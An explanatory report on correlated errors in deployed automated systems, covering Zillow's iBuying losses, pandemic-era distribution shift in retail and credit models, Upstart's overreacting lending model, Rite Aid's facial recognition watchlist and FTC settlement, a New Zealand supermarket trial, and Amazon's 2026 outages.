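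Redfin, a property broker with a small iBuying service, took the opposite approach. RealTrends (2021) quotes its chief executive, Glenn Kelman, as saying that Redfin began lowering its offers in March 2021 because it expected price growth to slow in the summer. By June, its offers assumed that homes would lose value before it could resell them. Redfin sold 388 homes through the service in the third quarter, and the division that ran it roughly broke even, with a profit of about $20,000. At least one competitor had anticipated the slowdown and acted on it, although a firm that buys so few homes can be cautious more easily than one that needs to grow.

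Buchak and colleagues write that iBuyers other than Zillow appear to have reduced their purchases in late 2021. That fits Redfin's account, but Opendoor was still expanding rapidly in the third quarter. Opendoor stayed in business after Zillow left, but this is weak evidence that its prices were right, because Piskorski reports that its net margins have been persistently negative, generally between −5% and −15% of revenue. Despite its caution, Redfin closed its service in 2022.

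### Model error, falling price growth or management

Allen Parker, Zillow's finance chief, gave the most detailed account of the failure on the earnings call. In the first half of 2021, prices rose faster than the company's forecasts. Encouraged by its first-quarter results, Zillow decided to buy homes more quickly. Prices rose much more slowly in the second half, and Zillow found that it had paid more for homes than it would get back after selling costs.

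A slowdown in price growth can cause a large loss even if prices never fall. Suppose a model predicts that prices will rise by 1.5% a month and they rise by only 0.5%. After four months, every home is worth about 4% less than forecast, whatever its size or condition. This shared error is caused by distribution shift, a change in the world that makes new cases differ from the model's training data. Zillow's earlier profits probably came partly from the same weakness, since a forecast that is too low in a rising market makes each resale look like a success. The gain of 5.76% in the second quarter was nearly three times Zillow's own limit. A firm that treated gains and losses outside the limit as equally serious would have taken that gain as evidence that its forecasts were unreliable.

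According to press reports after the closure, another cause was that managers had raised offers to win more sellers and limited pricing staff's power to lower them. When an analyst on the call asked what had gone wrong with the bidding, Barton blamed Zillow's inability to predict prices and did not mention such changes. But Parker's statement that the company chose to speed up its buying fits these reports, because a firm that wants more owners to accept usually has to pay more.

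If the reports are right, the managers' decision had the same effect as a fault in the model. Adding 3% to every offer costs as much as overestimating every home's value by 3%, and it also raises the number of homes the firm buys. Limits on staff would have made selection worse, because a person who looks at photographs or knows the street may spot a problem that the model cannot detect. The same staff would have been less likely to notice a market-wide slowdown from individual files. Redfin's adjustment applied to all its offers.

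Of these explanations, the slowdown has the strongest support, because margins fell across the industry at the same time. Management's decision to grow also has good support, because Zillow bought more than three homes for every one it sold, which determined how much a wrong forecast would cost. The size of the pricing error is also uncertain, because the write-down was itself a forecast. In November, Zillow expected its homes division to lose about $348 million in the fourth quarter before interest and certain other costs, but the division lost $206 million on that measure.

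Public property records show what Zillow paid for each home and what it sold the home for. Comparing those prices with local price trends could separate homes that were overpriced when Zillow bought them from homes that later gained less value than expected. The comparison could not show whether an excessive offer came from the model or from a manager's increase. That would require Zillow's internal records of the original estimate, any later changes and the final offer. The records would also have to include offers that owners refused, because even an unbiased model appears to overestimate prices when researchers look only at accepted offers.

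## Retail and bank models in the spring of 2020

The slowdown that upset Zillow's price forecasts affected one market, but within weeks in the spring of 2020, the Covid-19 pandemic changed what people bought, whether they travelled and whether they could repay their debts. Models with different makers and unrelated jobs failed at about the same time because their makers had trained them all on pre-pandemic data.

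Distribution shift can be covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but their relationship to the outcome does not, or concept drift, where that relationship changes. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (2021) describes a model that set the prices of extras for an international airline. One of its inputs was how many days before departure a customer tried to book, and the distribution of that number changed from March 2020. If late bookers merely became more common, a model that already priced correctly for them could still do so. But if they were now hurrying home before a border closed, they might pay far more for an extra bag than late bookers did in 2019, and the number of days would not distinguish the two groups.

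### Which retail systems failed

In less than a week at the end of February 2020, products related to Covid-19 took over the top ten Amazon search terms in several countries, Heaven (2020) reported in *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models*, an article for MIT Technology Review. Toilet paper, masks and hand sanitiser replaced phone cases, phone chargers and Lego. Heaven also collected accounts of automated systems that had run into problems. In June, Vanian (2020) reported figures from Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*.

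| System | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stock ordering at an Indian supplier of sauces | Bulk orders upset its forecasts | Account from Pactera Edge, a consultancy |
| Recommendations at a large streaming company | Problems after a rush of new subscribers | Account from Pactera Edge |
| Featurespace's detection of card fraud | Little affected | The company's own account |
| Instacart's predictions of what shops had in stock | A measure of accuracy fell from 93% to 61% | The company's own measurement |

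Only the last row contains a measurement. Pactera Edge advises firms whose systems have gone wrong, so it had a commercial reason to stress the failures.

Featurespace's founder told Heaven that people had kept their old habits but dropped large purchases and unfamiliar shops, which usually look suspicious. His engineers had to adjust only for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools. This shows that a large change in behaviour need not disrupt a model if it moves customers towards what the model already treats as normal. However, the account does not include the share of fraud that the system caught, and a system that raises few alarms may still miss fraud.

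Instacart's model estimates whether a shop will have an item, so that the app can suggest a replacement if it probably won't. From mid-March, customers were ordering toilet paper and eggs that had already sold out, and the model's reported accuracy fell. By 9 June it had recovered to about 85%, reversing three-quarters of the fall. Vanian describes this figure both as the accuracy of the predictions and as a measure of how many items shoppers found, so part of the fall may reflect emptier shelves rather than worse forecasts.

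### The Bank of England's survey

In August 2020, the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning and data science. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports the answers of 17 UK banks and nine foreign banks with UK operations, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Six insurers also replied, but the Bank excluded them because they were too few to represent their industry.

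Most of the eight questions were about the number of projects, their funding and the use of outside suppliers. Model performance was one of ten issues in the seventh question, and banks could report effects ranging from large and negative to large and positive. Nine of the 26 banks (about 35%) reported a negative effect. Bholat and colleagues think this was probably because of sudden changes in unemployment and in mortgage forbearance, in which a lender lets a borrower pause or reduce payments. Banks also had to recalibrate traditional models, so the problem was not limited to machine learning.

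The answers do not show how much accuracy the models lost or what that cost the banks. August was also too early for many of that spring's bad loans to have defaulted, so some banks may not yet have known of any harm. But nearly two-thirds of the banks reported no harm, and half said the pandemic had made machine learning more important to them.

### Payment holidays and default models

A payment holiday changes the meaning of a borrower's record. If the lender records a paused payment as missed, a careful borrower looks like a defaulter, but if the lender records it as paid, a borrower who has lost all income looks safe. Either way, the input no longer means what it did when the model was trained, which is concept drift.

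*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) tested mortgage-scoring models on loans made in 2020 and 2021. Codes for forbearance and similar arrangements appeared in 7.2% of the input records for loans from the first quarter of 2020, but in only about 0.5% of those for loans from 2021. Default rates were 0.68% for the 2020 loans and 1.00% for the 2021 loans, close to the earlier range of 0.83% to 0.89%, so this was a mild test. In the main comparison, two designs differed by only about 0.005 in AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays.

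AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. If a model doubled every borrower's predicted chance of default, its AUC would not change, but the bank would set aside far too much money. *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2024) reports an error of this kind. Mortgage defaults rose sharply in 2020, but only for that year. Payment holidays may have contributed, if lenders recorded paused payments as missed. Every model in the comparison, linear or tree-based, then predicted very high worst-case losses for 2021. Using several methods did not prevent the error, because all of them were trained on data that included the same unusual year.

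### Why a backup trained on the same history fails too

Suppose a supermarket has sold about 1,000 packs of toilet paper a week for three years, and five models trained on those sales forecast between 960 and 1,040 for next week. If the shop stocks the average of the five forecasts and customers ask for 3,000 packs, it will be about 2,000 short. The manager would have no warning of this from the forecasts, because they closely agree.

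*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) measured such shared failures in real supply-chain records. Lee used data from before February 2020 to train models for eight tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms or shipping conditions. The models produced a set of possible answers for each order, and Lee calibrated these sets on data from February to July so that about 90% of them would contain the right answer. On orders after July, that share fell by 0.1 percentage points for one task and by 77.1 percentage points for another.

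For each task, Lee trained 50 models from different random starting points. The task accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how far the rate fell, so on the three worst tasks, where the average fall exceeded 70 points, a second model of the same kind would usually have failed too. On one other task, the 50 models differed a good deal and a backup might have helped. On the worst tasks, the models also became more confident as they became less accurate, so a manager could not have used low confidence as a warning.

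The pandemic may not fully explain the failures. The worst ones occurred where models relied on transaction numbers, which change in any year, so such models would probably fail before long even in a stable economy.

A backup of a different design does somewhat better. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (2023) compared three families of neural networks that forecast electricity demand, all trained on data from 2009 to 2018. Most were less accurate in 2020, particularly in spring and summer, but one family lost much less accuracy than the others. The paper suggests that this family had fitted the old demand pattern less closely. If so, an operator who chose a backup for its past accuracy would have tended to reject the one that lost the least accuracy in 2020.

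### Shorter windows, manual overrides and simple rules

Instacart cut its model's training data from several weeks to ten days at most, and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. Its director of machine learning described the change to Vanian as a trade-off between the amount of data and its freshness. A shorter window increases random error but reduces a systematic one.

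Suppose a shop forecasts each day's sales as the average of recent days' sales. Sales normally average 100 a day with a standard deviation of 20, then demand suddenly doubles.

| | 28-day average | 10-day average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the forecast in normal times | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Forecast after seven days at 200 | 125 | 170 |
| Forecast for the first day back at 100, after ten days at 200 | 136 | 200 |

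The shorter window follows the surge much faster but has the larger error when the surge ends. The mortgage models had a similar error when they carried one bad year into the next year's forecasts.

*Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) provides some evidence in favour of short training windows. Models trained on a rolling six months of data predicted credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, better than a traditional rating model in China from 2020 to 2022. This comparison does not show whether they were as accurate as before. Forecasting less far ahead also helps. *Why robustness is key to deploying AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that most of the epidemic models that worked predicted only five days ahead.

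Other firms overrode their systems by hand. Amazon normally promotes sellers that use its warehouses, but in the spring it appeared to favour sellers that made their own deliveries, which would have eased pressure on those warehouses. The head of Nozzle, a consultancy for Amazon sellers, inferred this and told Heaven that such a change would be hard to make without manual intervention. Phrasee, whose software writes marketing copy, banned phrases such as "going viral" and "stock up".

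A list of banned phrases is a simple rule that a person can write in minutes without any data from the pandemic. Simple rules are useful fallbacks because they do not depend on the past data that caused the model's errors. The British government adopted a drastic rule for its Bounce Back Loans, under which it guaranteed each loan in full and lenders did not assess the borrower's creditworthiness. Bholat and colleagues count more than 1.6 million applications by October 2020. The rule let banks lend without relying on default models, but it moved the cost of bad loans to the government.

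Simple rules have systematic errors of their own. A shop that orders whatever it sold last week will order too little after running out of stock. If customers wanted 3,000 packs and the shop had 1,000, it records sales of 1,000. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023) calls such records censored demand data. Even if the records are recent, a model retrained on them will treat the limited supply as the demand. To correct this, the shop needs to know when it ran out, or how many customers searched for the item and could not buy it.

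### Alarms on inputs and outcomes

A firm can monitor its model's inputs, its outcomes or both. Input alarms are faster, because a lender sees a change in its applicants at once but may wait months to see whether they default. However, they can also flag harmless changes. When Lee applied standard input alarms to the eight supply-chain tasks, they flagged every task, including the one whose performance barely changed. The size of the measured shift was almost unrelated to the damage to performance. A model's reliance on its single most important input was a better guide. Across 16 tasks from nine fields, the correlation between this reliance and the later loss of coverage was 0.85, although the measure worked much less well for other types of model.

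Retailers can detect systematic error in outcomes with a tracking signal, which divides the running total of forecast errors by their average size. Suppose ten forecasts are each wrong by 50. If they are alternately too high and too low, the errors cancel and the signal is 0. If all ten are too low, the total is 500, and dividing it by the average size of 50 gives a signal of 10.

Even alarms based on outcomes can miss a change. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) simulates a case in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the overall error rate does not. This could happen at a bank if its model became less accurate for self-employed borrowers and more accurate for salaried ones. The paper's method detected the change by checking whether new data would pull the model's parameters in a consistent direction.

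The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) called for more continuous monitoring in place of one-off validation. Firms also need to decide in advance which automated actions to stop when monitoring raises an alarm. Fortune's *This is not a drill* (2020) contrasts a badly placed advertisement with $1 million of goods sent to a shop that has closed. A firm can let the advertising system run while staff investigate, but it should hold the delivery.

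### Whether people adapted faster

Human forecasters did not foresee the pandemic either, and shoppers' decisions were highly correlated, since millions stockpiled the same goods. But people had information that the models lacked. A retail buyer who heard on Friday that the government would close shops on Monday could cancel a delivery before any sales figure had changed.

Company accounts suggest that people helped. The head of Nozzle told Heaven that firms need staff who can connect events to what their algorithms are doing, because an algorithm would never detect some of the changes. Vanian (2020) reports that analysts used their own judgment to decide how far to trust affected models. None of these accounts compares people's forecasts with a model's for the same products in the same weeks, so whether people adapted faster has not been measured. People could certainly react to news sooner,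 but a quick override may still be wrong. A retailer could test this by saving the model's forecast whenever someone changes it and comparing both versions with actual demand.

### A lending model that overreacted in 2025

More than 100 banks and credit unions use models from Upstart, an American company, to assess loans. Upstart has tried to solve the problem of slow adaptation by regularly recalibrating its model to economic conditions. Upstart (2025) told investors that in the third quarter of 2025, its models responded to signs of economic stress by approving fewer applicants and raising interest rates. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. With just over 2 million applications, this meant about 66,000 fewer loans than at the previous rate.

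Upstart's index of the economy's effect on loan losses had risen only modestly in July and August. Chief executive Dave Girouard admitted that the model had overreacted, and analysts at the bank Jefferies found the company's explanation confusing, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) reports that an investor has since sued, alleging that Upstart had calibrated the model too conservatively. The court has not yet tested that claim in the proceedings the article describes.

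Upstart's technology chief, Paul Gu, attributed part of the model's behaviour to sampling variance, the random error in estimating risk from a limited number of loans. Suppose that, by chance, a recent sample of borrowers looks 5% riskier than borrowers in general. If a model is calibrated to that sample, the random error in the data becomes a systematic error in lending, because the model treats every applicant as 5% riskier until the next recalibration. A human underwriter who drew the wrong lesson from a few bad loans would affect only their own applicants.

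Girouard argued that overreacting is better than underreacting because the model did revert. This is plausible for the lenders, since a bad loan can lose money for years, while a cautious quarter loses only some business. But overreaction is harder to detect, because lenders eventually find out which of their loans went bad but never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

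## Facial recognition in Rite Aid stores

A shop that mistakes a customer for a known thief can discover the mistake within a minute by asking for identification, unlike a lender that wrongly refuses an applicant. But the discovery helps other shops only if somebody records it. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in some of its stores from 2012 to 2020 to keep out people it suspected of shoplifting and other offences. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, alleged in a complaint that the system produced thousands of false matches and that staff followed, searched and expelled innocent customers because of them. Rite Aid settled without a trial and neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court has tested the FTC's evidence.

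### From a photograph to an instruction

Rite Aid's stores shared a watchlist with at least tens of thousands of entries. Each entry had a photograph and whatever the company knew about the person. Staff took the photographs from security cameras and mobile phones, and sometimes copied driving licences or pictures on a video screen. Rite Aid's written standards called for even lighting, a neutral expression and no glasses, but many of the images were blurred or dark, or showed a face turned away from the camera. The company trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the images indefinitely.

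Cameras photographed customers as they came in, and software from an outside vendor compared each face with the watchlist. The software gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, the system sent an alert to employees' phones. The alert contained both photographs and an instruction, but usually not the score, so a match that had barely passed looked the same as a near-certain one. For most watchlist entries, the instruction was "Approach and Identify". Employees who believed the match was accurate had to approach the customer, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

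A long shared watchlist makes false alerts common even if each comparison is very accurate. Suppose an innocent customer has a one-in-a-million chance of matching any one entry. With 30,000 entries, about 3% of innocent customers will set off an alert, which is about 30 false alerts a day in a store with 1,000 daily customers. If the store compared its customers only with 100 people reported by its own staff, it would have about one false alert every ten days.

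### One image and 900 alerts

In one five-day period, a single image on the watchlist set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, more than half of the stores that used the system. New York and Los Angeles each had hundreds of alerts, Philadelphia had over 100, and there were others in cities including Detroit, Seattle and Norfolk, Virginia. The FTC alleges that employees acted on several of the alerts, in some cases by asking customers to leave.

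The alerts averaged about 1.4 per store per day. An employee who saw one alert on Monday and two on Tuesday had little reason to suspect an error, because a persistent shoplifter would produce the same pattern. The error was obvious only in the pooled records, since nobody could have visited more than 130 stores across the United States in five days.

The software may still have rejected nearly everyone it compared with this image. If each store had 1,000 visitors a day, 130 stores would have had 650,000 visits over the five days, and the software would have wrongly matched about one visit in 720. Its average accuracy would have been 99.86%, which would look excellent in a test.

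A guard who misremembers a shoplifter's face might stop as many innocent people in one shop as a facial recognition system would. But guards in other cities never saw the shoplifter, so their mistakes will affect different customers. A colleague who knows the customer may also step in. When stores share an image of a suspect, a customer who resembles the suspect risks an alert in every participating store until somebody deletes the image.

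The pooled records contained many other impossible or unlikely matches. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system generated over 5,000 alerts in stores more than 100 miles from the one that had added the image. Over 2,000 alerts came so close in time to another alert for the same image at a distant store that one person could not plausibly have caused both. On 16 May 2020, employees in a Bronx store added an image that had set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of the system's alerts in that period. Over 99% of the alerts for that image came from stores in or near Los Angeles.

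Systematic errors can be easy to correct once somebody finds them. Deleting the Bronx image would have removed almost a twentieth of all alerts, although it was only one of tens of thousands of entries. Organisations usually need to know the right answers to detect a bias, as in Kahneman's example of the hidden bull's-eye, but staff could detect this one without identifying any customers, because a person cannot be in New York and Los Angeles at the same time. A rule that suspended any image matched in two distant cities within an hour would probably have caught the 900-alert image on its first day.

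### Missing tests and records

The FTC alleges that Rite Aid never tested the software's accuracy before using it or asked either of its two vendors for test results. The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. The second vendor's alerts carried a notice that the match was only "PROBABLE". Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores but did not measure the rate of false matches. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

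The first vendor's system could not record whether an alert was correct. The second vendor's system let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match", and company policy required them to record the outcome of every alert. Between December 2019 and July 2020, they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. For the Bronx image, they recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of alerts, and all of those outcomes were bad matches. For an image from a store near Seattle, over three-quarters of the recorded outcomes were bad matches, but Rite Aid kept the image on the watchlist. Employees at some stores had therefore identified errors, but the company did not use their reports to protect customers at other stores.

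These records cannot give an overall rate of false matches, because employees may have been more likely to report an alert when it was plainly wrong. But an employee who wrongly accepted a match would not have reported it as bad.

### Errors by race and sex

About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest ethnic group, but only about 40% of the stores with facial recognition were in such areas. Even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone, Black, Asian and Latino customers would have been more exposed to false alerts.

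The FTC also alleges that the software was less accurate for some groups. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores than alerts in mainly white areas. Alerts for watchlist entries with typically female names were also significantly more likely to have low scores, and alerts with low scores were more often false. This evidence is indirect because the areas and names only approximate customers' race and sex, and Rite Aid never measured false matches by either. But it fits the FTC's wider point that many facial recognition systems produce more false matches for Black and Asian faces and more errors for women.

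Averaging over all customers would hide this kind of error, because the harm falls repeatedly on the same groups. In one incident, employees called the police and asked a Black woman to leave because of an alert for an image they described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, who was so distraught that her mother missed work.

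### Whether staff were an independent check

Employees had to judge each match before acting, so Rite Aid could describe them as a second check on the software. A second check adds the most protection when its errors are independent of those of the first, but for several reasons the employees' errors were not independent of the software's.

Employees compared the customer with the same poor photograph that the software had used, so a blurred image was a source of error for both. The software also flagged only the customers who most resembled somebody on the watchlist. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a similar problem for fingerprint examiners. A search of a large database often returns prints that closely resemble the unknown print but belong to somebody else, and examiners are most likely to misidentify these. As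 in Knight and Leveson's experiment, two judges can err on the same case because it is hard for both.

Employees were also poorly prepared. Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training, but the company almost never confirmed that employees had received it, and the materials mainly covered how to use the software. Nobody taught employees how to compare two faces. Rite Aid told them to call out the name on the watchlist entry before asking a customer to leave, which would have been a better check because it used different information. But by July 2020, most entries had no name. Employees recorded thousands of occasions when they asked customers to leave because of a match to a nameless entry.

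Employees sometimes went further than the alerts required. When an alert told them to observe a customer or provide customer service, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than they recorded observing the customer. Human review therefore made some of the software's errors more harmful. Employees did recognise the mistake in the case of the "white lady with blonde hair", but only after they had called the police.

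### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Experiments have found it in tasks similar to those of Rite Aid's staff. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair came with a label from an invented algorithm. The label was right in 60% of trials, wrong in 20% and "unresolved" in the rest. People were less accurate when the label was wrong, even though the researchers had told them to ignore it. The paper's newer experiment found that people relied more on the algorithm when they were short of time, as an employee is when a customer is walking through the shop.

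Two experiments from 2026 measured how often people abandon their own judgment for wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, medical experts estimated whether the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their answer. In 560 assessments, they switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned correct answers, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

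*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants first identified something on their own, then received advice from an AI system. The rates of automation bias, which the paper defines as switching to incorrect advice, were 3.9% and 9.0% in the two groups.

These rates may understate the problem in a shop. In both experiments, people formed their own opinion before they saw the machine's, but a Rite Aid employee saw the alert first. The 7% for medical experts is also a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the experts accepted wrong advice more than 7% of the time when the AI gave it. Even if employees had accepted only 7% of the 900 false alerts generated by one photograph, they would have confronted 63 people.

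The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if this took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Checking a match at Rite Aid also took effort, because employees had to confront a stranger or delay following an instruction from the company.

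However, studies do not always find automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no knowledge of the task and no stake in the result. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work, and a few other studies of experts at their usual work found only weak evidence of it. Training and incentives may therefore make human review much more useful. Rite Aid's employees were doing a real job, but they had little training in comparing faces and suffered little of the harm from a false accusation.

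### The settlement and Rite Aid's reply

A federal judge signed the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) on 23 February 2024. It bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance in its shops or online for five years. The company had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them.

If Rite Aid uses any permitted system of this kind, including facial recognition after the ban, it must:

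- test the system before deployment and every year, under realistic conditions, and check whether error rates differ by characteristics such as race and sex;
- record whether each output was inaccurate and what staff did in response;
- train staff every year, including on automation bias;
- review stored images at least monthly and remove any associated with two or more inaccurate outputs.

The last rule would probably have removed the Bronx image at the first review, despite the incomplete records. But a monthly review is too slow for an image that sets off 900 alerts in five days. It also relies heavily on staff to recognise false matches, so if they accept every false match from an image, that image could stay on the list until a customer complains. An automatic check for impossible journeys would catch some of these images because it does not depend on staff's judgments.

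Rite Aid said it "fundamentally disagree[d]" with the facial recognition allegations, Fox Business reported. It described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores, and said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation began. This reply concerns the scale and timing of the programme more than the accuracy of its alerts. The FTC says the programme ran in hundreds of stores. The 900-alert episode involved about 130 stores, a majority of those using the system, so fewer than about 260 stores were using it at that time.

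### Two-person checks in New Zealand supermarkets

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket company, used facial recognition in 25 shops from 8 February to 7 September 2024, with much stricter controls than Rite Aid. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner, New Zealand's privacy regulator, published its assessment in June 2025. *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* reports that the shops scanned almost 226 million faces, including repeat scans of the same person. The system raised 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them.

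| | Rite Aid, as alleged | Foodstuffs North Island trial |
|---|---|---|
| Watchlist | Shared between stores | Separate for each shop |
| Reasons for listing | Suspected shoplifting and other offences | Seriously harmful behaviour, particularly violence |
| Alerts | Over 20,000 between mid-May and July 2020 | 1,742 in seven months |
| Check before acting | An employee's impression | Two trained employees |
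| Outcomes | None recorded for about two-thirds of alerts | 1,208 alerts confirmed, but some notes unclear |

*Rite Aid's total is a calculation from the Bronx image's share of alerts.*

Staff did not confirm 534 of the alerts (31%), so they did not accept every match the software suggested. RNZ (2025), the public broadcaster, reported that staff still approached nine people after misidentifying them and asked two of them to leave. If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false, the nine wrongful approaches would be equivalent to about 1.7% of them.

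The true figure could be higher. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen's critical article for a civil liberties group, cites the inquiry's estimate that the checking process failed in up to 13 cases. These include cases where staff approached someone without two people's approval and mistakes discovered afterwards. In another 104 cases, staff notes did not make clear whether the match was correct, whether staff had approached the person, or both. Sagen treats all 117 as potential failures, or 22% of the unconfirmed alerts. The 117 is an upper limit on the documented failures, since many of the unclear cases may have been correct matches. But if both employees wrongly confirmed a match and nobody complained, it would be counted among the 1,208 confirmed matches.

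The results also do not show how much the second employee added, because there was no comparison with a single check. Another person's opinion can influence a judgment, just as an algorithm's can. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes an experiment in which invented answers attributed to another person biased people's decisions about whether two faces matched. If the second employee hears the first say "yes", the two checks are not independent. A shop could ask each employee to record a verdict before seeing the other's, and occasionally add false alerts to measure how often both accept them.

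Other changes during the trial also make it hard to isolate the effect of the two-person check. Foodstuffs raised the match threshold from 90% to 92.5%. Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* quotes the inquiry's finding that there were no further harmful incidents after changes to the threshold, image quality, alert checking and training. Any of these changes could have been responsible. Poor images had been a problem in this trial too. According to Sagen, the inquiry named the failure to check for them as one of four factors in a serious misidentification.

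Separate watchlists have a clearer advantage, because a bad image in one shop cannot set off alerts in the other 24. They do not protect against a weakness in the software. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner warned in its *FRT Inquiry* (2025) summary that the software lacked training data for New Zealand's population and might be biased against Māori and Pacific people. The Office required human checks to reduce this risk. These checks will help less if staff also find those faces harder to distinguish, so it is important that the Commissioner also asked Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affects both accuracy and staff responses.

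The Commissioner found that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act and reduced harmful behaviour. However, according to a passage quoted by Sagen, the trial's independent evaluator thought the technology had most likely increased the chance of false approaches, because staff approached more people overall. Even a system that is more accurate than a guard's memory can therefore lead to more false accusations if staff act more often.

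Foodstuffs is still using the system. Its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (August 2026) sets the threshold at 93% and keeps both the two-person check and the separate watchlists. Two employees must now also check each person's eligibility and the quality of the image before adding anyone to a watchlist, which addresses errors that start with a bad watchlist entry. The company keeps a record of each alert, without the customer's image, for three years to allow review and audit. Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores* reports that Foodstuffs' South Island counterpart is running its own trial with software from the same vendor. A bias in that software could therefore affect shoppers on both islands.

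## Amazon's shop outages of March 2026

Each Foodstuffs shop had its own watchlist, so a bad image affected only that shop. An online retailer serves millions of customers through the same systems, so one faulty change can stop sales to all of them at once. Amazon had two costly failures of this kind in the first week of March 2026.

Business Insider reported on internal documents that linked the outage of 2 March to Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, and put the loss at about 120,000 orders. The documents attributed the outage of 5 March to a change that one operator could make alone, and put the loss at about 6.3 million orders. The Indian broadcaster NDTV and other outlets repeated this reporting, so the figures have a single source. Amazon gave no order figures in its public statement.

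During the second outage, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for nearly six hours. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that more than 22,000 users complained to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, and that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". The complaints cannot confirm the figure of 6.3 million lost orders, because most people who fail to buy something don't report it. That figure must be an estimate, since nobody can count orders that customers never placed, and some of those customers probably ordered later.

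### The dispute over AI

According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Amazon told staff in a briefing note that there had been a "trend of incidents" in recent months. Amazon wrote that their characteristics included a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected many systems or customers, and "Gen-AI assisted changes". It added that safeguards for new uses of generative AI were "not yet fully established". Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that a reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted from a document before the meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times had seen both versions.

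Amazon replied the next day that the week's outages were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon did not say which outage this was, but it was probably the one on 2 March, which the internal documents linked to Q.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The briefing note covered several months, while Amazon's statement covered one week. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing any AI-written code, for example when an engineer follows a tool's advice by hand. Amazon's claim that the cause of this incident was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because by its own account the engineer acted on an AI tool's mistake. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, makes the same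 objection. But Amazon also said that its systems had let one user's error spread further than it should have, which is a fair criticism of those systems whatever caused the error.

Neither account shows whether AI tools make outages more common. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that they do, but it has released no data that would allow an independent check, as The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes. The Financial Times counted four serious incidents in the week, and Amazon says one involved AI. One in four would be fewer than expected if engineers used AI for half of all changes, but more than expected if they used it for a tenth. Either way, four incidents are too few to settle the question.

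Industry surveys do not settle the question either. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites a survey of 200 engineering leaders by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. In it, 94% rated AI-generated code above human code at review, but 78% reported more incidents that they traced to AI-generated code. Another company, Faros AI, found that the number of changes merged without any review had risen by 31.3%. paddo points out that neither source links individual changes to later failures.

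### Why the reach of a change matters

Amazon lost about 52 times as many orders in the 5 March outage as in the 2 March outage, and the documents did not attribute the larger outage to AI. Two incidents cannot show that AI-assisted changes usually do less harm, but simple arithmetic shows why the reach of a change can matter more than who or what made it.

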